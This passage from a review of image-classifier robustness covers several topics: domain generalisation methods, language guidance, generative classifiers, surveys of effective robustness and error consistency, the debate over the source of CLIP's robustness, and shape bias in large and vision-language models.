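To explain these results, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) suggest in *Finding lost DG* that each method's success depends mostly on how it balances training error against the complexity of the network. They recommend ordinary average-error training with regularisation, and choosing the settings by leaving out one training source at a time. Their experiments on the same collections support this, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that leaving out a source worked less well than ordinary validation.

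*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a penalty to the loss can also raise training error enough to hurt accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. It proposes minimising the penalty only among networks where small changes can no longer lower the training loss.

A new objective can still do much better in a case designed around a known shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results on coloured digits whose link between colour and label is reversed in the test. Its method scored 59.9%, compared with 21.1% for average-error training, 21.5% for invariant risk minimisation and 21.2% for worst-group training. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the other three methods were still relying on the colour link from training.

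### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has already learned the right features, changing how the last layer uses them may be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes freezing the rest of the network and fitting a new last layer to a small set of images with the same number from each group.

In the two-cue example, a balanced set would contain as many cats with dog-like textures as cats with cat-like ones, and likewise for dogs. Texture would then indicate the correct class half the time, so its best weight would be log(0.5/0.5) = 0. Shape would keep its weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the new last layer would use shape alone. This works only if the frozen layers represent shape in a form the last layer can use. Hermann and colleagues found some evidence that they do: simple classifiers could recover shape from networks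 that mostly classified images by texture.

Last-layer retraining leaves the loss unchanged and changes the mix of images, so it is a data fix applied to one layer. It also requires someone to identify the misleading cue and collect balanced examples. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on realistic medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the network remains susceptible to misleading cues.

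### Guidance from a language model

A class label doesn't tell a network that cats resemble dogs more than trucks. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tried to add such information with a language model. The simpler of their two methods turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers, then adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\ell+\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\cos(z_i,z_j)-\cos(e_{y_i},e_{y_j})\Big)^2$$

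Here z_i is the network's feature vector for image i, and e_{y_i} is the description of that image's class, also as a vector. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The penalty is zero when each pair of images is exactly as similar as the descriptions of their classes. The second method passes the image features through a frozen block from a language model before classification and adds no penalty.

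Both methods use the same training images and labels as the baseline, but they add information the language model learned from text. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Test | Baseline | Matching descriptions | Frozen language block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R, after training on Tiny ImageNet | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
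| Faces with misleading hair colour | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |

In the face test, the network has to tell men from women after training mostly on blonde women and non-blond men. Gowda and colleagues also report that both methods lost less accuracy on stylised pictures and classified more cue-conflict images by shape. They did not test common corruptions such as fog or blur.

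The meaning of the descriptions explains only part of the gain on faces. With shuffled descriptions, accuracy was 68.9%, so 7.6 of the 10.8 points remained. Faces are a poor test of this, though, because swapping the descriptions of the only two classes would leave every similarity in the penalty unchanged. On CIFAR-10, shuffled descriptions lowered accuracy to 93.1%, below the baseline, which is better evidence that their content matters. For the frozen block, scrambling the language model's weights still left 9.7 of the 14.6 points gained on faces. A block with random weights gave no gain on average, so the gain may come partly from the typical size and spread of trained weights.

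### Image generators as classifiers

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class given a picture, while a generative classifier chooses the class under which the picture is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests that this should discourage shortcuts, because the model has to account for the whole picture and not just the easiest cue. The paper finds that generative classifiers scale better on shifted test data than ordinary ones, without anyone having to identify the misleading cue.

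Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned existing text-to-image generators into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. For every class, let the generator remove the noise while using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name.
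3. Choose the class whose result is closest to the test picture, averaged over many noise samples.

The formula is

$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\big\|x-\tilde x_\theta(x_t,y,t)\big\|^2\Big],\qquad w_t=e^{-7t}$$

where x_t is the picture with noise ε at level t, between 0 and 1, and x̃_θ is the generator's reconstruction. The weight w_t falls to about 0.001 at the highest noise level, so lightly noised pictures count most. Parti, the third generator, builds pictures piece by piece and gives their probability directly.

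The next table compares the generators with ordinary classifiers. The last column is accuracy across seventeen sets of distorted or restyled pictures.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ViT-L, larger labelled set | 42% | 73% |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion images | 87% | 80% |

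All three generators have a shape bias within a few points of people's average of 96%. Yet Parti is only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 on the altered pictures, and the ViT-L is more accurate than any of the generators, although its shape bias is less than half theirs. A human-like preference for shape is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy on these pictures.

Jaini and colleagues did not match training data, model size or image resolution across the models, so their comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the generative objective. Imagen's test images were only 64 pixels wide, which removes some fine texture, but Stable Diffusion's were 512 pixels wide and it still had a shape bias of 93%.

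Another experiment points to the data. The team trained a ResNet-50 as an ordinary classifier but added the kind of noise that diffusion models train on to its training pictures. Shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, while accuracy on the altered pictures barely changed, from 56% to 57%. Adding noise to the test pictures as well raised shape bias to 78% but lowered accuracy to 43%. Noise can therefore produce much of the preference for shape without a generative objective. It can't be the only cause, since Parti also has a high shape bias and is not a diffusion model. The generators are far too slow for practical classification because they need a separate calculation for every class.

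### Copying the structure of a robust network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *BIRD* uses it to pass on robustness to common corruptions. The student learns from its usual labels while matching the teacher's view of which pictures resemble each other:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(U,V)\big),\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(U,V)=\frac{\|V^{\top}U\|_F^2}{\|U^{\top}U\|_F\,\|V^{\top}V\|_F}$$

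The matrices U and V hold the two networks' features for a batch of pictures, with each feature's average subtracted. The double bars denote a matrix's overall size. CKA is 1 when the similarities among the pictures have the same pattern in both networks. The paper's version squares the norms in the denominator, probably by mistake, because identical features would then not score 1. The method resembles language guidance, but the target similarities come from a robust image network, and the two networks can have different classes.

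The student trains only on the clean pictures that the baseline uses. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy over clean pictures and the four held-out corruptions rose from 52.0% to 57.4%. Matching the teacher's individual feature values gave only 52.2%, so the gain seems to come from the similarities. Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.9%.

The robustness still comes from altered images, because the teacher trained on fifteen corruptions. Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset similarly depended on an earlier network that was already robust. Training the student directly on corrupted images works much better. Averaged over three architectures, the CIFAR-100 students recovered about a third of the gap between ordinary training and direct training on corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, students recovered 16% of the gap with a teacher trained on CIFAR-10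 and 23% with one trained on CIFAR-100.

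## Comparisons across many finished models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a few networks and compared them. In a survey, researchers instead collect dozens or hundreds of finished networks, usually from many teams, and run them all on the same tests. This shows whether a pattern holds beyond the few networks in which someone first noticed it. Clear exceptions can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that a network needs a high shape bias to be robust.

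Surveys are much weaker evidence about causes. A network trained on a billion images usually also has more weights, a different objective and a longer training run than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If it is more robust, the data or any of these other differences could be the reason. Statistical adjustment helps only if the survey includes networks that differ in one of these factors but not in the others.

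### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one network scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points to the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

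The team fitted a curve β to 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. The curve predicts accuracy on the shifted images from clean accuracy. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

If the curve predicts 68% for a network with 80% clean accuracy, and the network scores 75%, its effective robustness is 7 points.

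Clean accuracy explains almost all the variation in the 78 networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected with ImageNet's original procedure. It explains 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and against random backgrounds. Better architectures therefore did better on shifted photographs mainly because they were more accurate in general.

Effective robustness can rise because clean accuracy falls, so Taori and colleagues also measured how much each method changed a network's accuracy on the shifted images. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on sets of nearly identical video frames, scored by the worst frame in each set. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

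### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

The survey included 86 networks modified to improve robustness. Several had high effective robustness on artificial corruptions, but this was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. No single corruption consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts either.

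A likely reason is that the two kinds of test change different things. Noise and blur alter a picture's pixels but leave its content the same. ImageNetV2 contains clear photographs that differ from the originals in less obvious ways, such as the choice of objects, scenes and lighting. Because these photographs have no added noise, having learned to ignore noise doesn't help a network classify them.

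Gains did carry over to ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, and one adversarially trained network had 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. The same methods may help because renditions, like many corruptions, change an object's surface appearance. The finding that robustness seldom carries over therefore depends partly on which natural shifts are tested.

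Only larger training sets helped on several natural shifts, and the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Effective robustness there was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for Noisy Student, which was trained partly on its own predicted labels for 300 million pictures. It was −0.2 for another network trained on the same 300 million pictures. On ImageNet-R, extra data added as much as 29.1 points.

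Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone matters by training networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, as it did when they reduced the number of classes. More pictures of the same kind apparently don't improve effective robustness, although the experiment covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet.

### Fifty-two networks and ninety people

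*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on seventeen sets of altered pictures. Five sets change the style or isolate a cue: sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The other twelve apply distortions such as noise, low contrast, blur and rotation. Unlike in the 2018 experiments on distortions, the team showed the same pictures to several people, so it could compare answers picture by picture.

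The table gives results for some of the networks. Error consistency, explained below, measures how closely the pictures a network gets wrong match those a person gets wrong.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 1 million | 50.1% | 0.24 |
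| ViT-S, a small transformer | 1 million | 57.9% | 0.22 |
| BiT-M, a ResNet-50 | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.24 |
| SWSL, a ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |
| ViT-L, a large transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| CLIP, a transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |

The ViT-L was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time. Even so, on most of the test sets, the best networks had closed the gap that Geirhos and colleagues had measured three years earlier.

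The three ResNet-50s show the effect of data most clearly. Accuracy was 9.5 points higher with 14 million training images than with one million, but only another 2.3 points higher with 940 million. The three also differ in their labels, training methods and some details of the architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. In a regression over all 52 networks, a large training set was strongly associated with higher accuracy. Transformers had no significant overall advantage, though the benefit of data depended on the architecture.

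Self-supervised networks mostly scored like supervised ones, though SimCLR was an exception on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtered pictures. Networks trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation were just as robust to noise as SimCLR. As Hermann and colleagues found for shape bias, the augmentation mattered for robustness and the self-supervised objective made little difference.

Adversarial training reduced robustness. As the limit on the perturbations grew, the networks' shape bias rose steadily, but their average accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees roughly halved these networks' accuracy.

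### Mistakes on the same pictures

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Error consistency compares how often they are both right or both wrong, o, with how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent, e:

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

If two classifiers are each right on 80% of pictures, the agreement expected by chance is e = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

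Noisy Student, the most accurate network in the study, has a lower error consistency with people than the standard ResNet-50 does. CLIP has the highest, but it is still well below the consistency between people. On twelve of the test sets, networks could match or beat people's accuracy without making more human-like mistakes. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were more robust than the networks, and the more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes.

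Training images seem to affect these mistakes more than architecture does. On sketches, the error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, was 0.74. It was 0.44 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet. On stylised pictures the figures were 0.56 and 0.09, but on silhouettes they were almost equal (0.71 and 0.67). In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) treat agreement on individual pictures as a much stricter test than equal accuracy. They call current networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects.

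### Shape bias with the architecture held fixed

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, removed two of the main confounding factors, architecture and training data. All 48 networks in their main analysis are unmodified ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet images. The networks differ only in how they were trained, and the methods cover augmentation, stylised images, adversarial training, self-supervision and modern training recipes. Gavrikov and Keuper also ran every test themselves, because published scores often come from images that teams resized or cropped in different ways.

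The table shows six of the networks. The ImageNet-C scores cover all nineteen corruptions, including the four meant for tuning. PixMix blends training photographs with fractals and similar patterns.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 24.1% |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 36.8% | 30.1% |
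| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 31.9% | 18.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 51.3% | 32.6% |
| PixMix | 0.26 | 78.1% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 29.2% |
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 28.4% |

The modern recipe produces a stronger texture bias than standard training, yet its network is 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate on corrupted images. Its higher clean accuracy accounts for part of this gain, but it also keeps more of that accuracy on ImageNet-C, 62% compared with the standard network's 54%. PixMix has the highest score of all 48 networks on ImageNet-C̄, with a shape bias only slightly above the baseline's. The two networks in the table with the highest shape bias are less accurate than the standard network on both sets of corruptions. Shape bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for corruption robustness in a ResNet-50.

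Over the whole collection, clean accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among the networks without adversarial training, higher shape bias correlated with better results on sketches, renditions and stylised pictures, but not with robustness to corruption. Golpayegani and colleagues found the same pattern with 39 augmentations on 100 classes. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell. A survey of these networks could therefore have reported that shape bias helps or that it hurts, depending on whether it included only those with mild adversarial training or only those with strong.

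Gavrikov and Keuper also tested how well each network recognises pictures filtered to remove broad gradients. Networks with some ability to do this generalised better on everything except adversarial perturbations, even though people can hardly see anything in such pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that this link could reflect shortcuts shared by the test sets. None of the biases they measured could predict generalisation on its own.

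### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP is the best-known network that is unusually robust to natural shifts. Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP networks lose about 6. CLIP's training also differed from theirs in almost every way: it used 400 million web pictures, captions instead of class labels, and a contrastive objective, which pulls each picture's features towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

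Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate these differences by experiment. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr to use as captions. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on these photographs, some with CLIP's objective on the captions and others with ordinary training on the labels. The caption-trained networks followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet networks, so neither the captions nor the objective gave them extra robustness.

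Fang and colleagues also used SimCLR to train a network on 15 million captioned web pictures, leaving out the captions. They then fine-tuned it on class labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. The resulting network used no language model and came close to the accuracy of CLIP training. They conclude that the diversity of the training pictures is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. They argue that captions help indirectly, by making it possible to use varied web pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

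In the captioned ImageNet experiment, the best caption-trained network correctly classified only 31.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.7% of sketches. At such low accuracy, a real advantage on sketches would be hard to detect. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

Results on artificial distortions also complicate the data explanation. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 instead of the transformer did surprisingly badly on most of their test sets. It probably learned from the same web pictures, and if so, those pictures are not enough by themselves to make a model robust. Better labels don't explain CLIP's results either, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels CLIP supplied was no more robust than a standard one.

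Another possibility is that the web pictures include the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, an open collection of web pictures used to train versions of CLIP. ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when the collection contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a copy.

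The team therefore removed the advantage and retrained CLIP. For each test picture t, they measured its similarity s to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web picture that was closer to t than that. The remaining collection D̃ satisfies

$$\max_{x\in\tilde D}\,s(t,x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x)\qquad\text{for every test picture }t$$

Accuracy fell on some test sets, but CLIP's overall performance stayed high. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of its advantage.

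This supports Fang and colleagues, with some limits. The rule limits how similar the nearest web picture may be, but not how many moderately similar ones remain. The collection could still contain far more drawings than ImageNet, and that may be part of what makes it diverse. The similarity measure also comes from a CLIP network, so it may miss resemblances that CLIP's features don't capture. The tests covered natural shifts and renditions, but not noise or fog.

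The size of a training set seems to matter less than which images it contains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected 100 million web images by discarding those least similar to six test sets. CLIP trained on these images was about as accurate as CLIP trained on twice as many.

### Shape bias in large models

ViT-22B, a vision transformer from Google Research, has 22 billion weights, while the largest earlier model of its type had 4 billion. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's balance between shape and texture was the closest to people's at the time. Its shape bias of 87% is about twice that of the much smaller ViT-L in the comparison with image generators. The two models also differ in training data, so the increase could come from either size or data.

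More data does not always raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on an extra 100 million images. It was generally more accurate than the baseline but had the same shape bias, 0.21. Kim and colleagues also showed that a higher shape-bias score does not prove that a model recognizes shapes better.

Vision-language models combine an image network, often CLIP's, with a language model that answers questions about the picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked them to choose among the sixteen categories. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, averaging about 62%. When the models wrote captions instead, the average was 64%.

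Most of these scores are above the roughly 60% of a common CLIP network, which the team takes as a sign that adding language changes how a model uses visual cues. But when the team compared the shape bias of eleven models with that of their own image networks, the difference was statistically significant in four cases, with two increases and two decreases. Adding a language model evidently changes some answers, but not consistently in favour of shape.

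### Changing the preference with a prompt

A prompt can shift a model's shape bias without retraining. The team told the models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used a language model to search for more effective wordings. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the search found prompts that gave shape biases from 49% to 72%, with little change in how often the model named one of the two cues. Because the search used the test images themselves, this range shows what is possible but doesn't predict what a new prompt would achieve on new pictures.

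Prompts asking for texture usually had more effect than prompts asking for shape, which gave about the same results as the neutral question. Instructions also had a limited effect on people. In the 2018 study, those told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested newer models on seven other conflicts. One combines the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, so broad areas of light and dark show one object and fine detail shows the other. The table gives each object's share of the answers that named one of the two.

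| | Low-frequency object, neutral prompt | Low-frequency object, when asked for | High-frequency object, neutral prompt | High-frequency object, when asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | | 20.5% | |
| Gemma 4 12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 39.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 58.2% |

All three models use fine detail more than people do, though the human result depends on viewing distance, which the online study didn't control. The comparison doesn't measure texture bias, because high frequencies also contain the sharp edges of objects, but it shows that recent multimodal models still weigh visual cues differently from people.

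Prompts shifted these answers by only 7 to 14 points. When told to name the object on the left or right, the same models did so almost perfectly, so they had no general difficulty with instructions. Simple classifiers trained on the models' visual features could only weakly recover several of the cues that resisted prompting, which suggests that the language model received little information about those cues.

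The team then froze the image network's weights and trained a few extra inputs for it. For the frequency conflict and a conflict between foreground and background, these inputs raised the share of answers that named the chosen object to between 87% and 99%. Prompts reached at most 68% on the same models. A model's preference between cues can therefore change greatly without any change to its weights, but that does not make the model better at recognising corrupted pictures.

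### Scores on corrupted images

Few scores on ImageNet-C or the original cue-conflict images have been published for the leading multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. One reason may be that ImageNet-C no longer separates strong models well. When Li and colleagues tested networks on a sixteen-category version of it in 2025, accuracy levelled off among the better ones. The same networks still differed widely on LAION-C, the set of six artificial distortions designed to be unlike web pictures.

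It is also unclear how much further scale will help. Wang and colleagues tested networks from early convolutional ones to recent large models on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and two other sets of corruptions. They found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training set, and that large models gain very little for their extra computation. This seems to conflict with the 2021 comparison, in which networks trained on more data did much better. But both results would fit a benefit that levels off, since the three ResNet-50s in that comparison already showed most of the gain at 14 million images.
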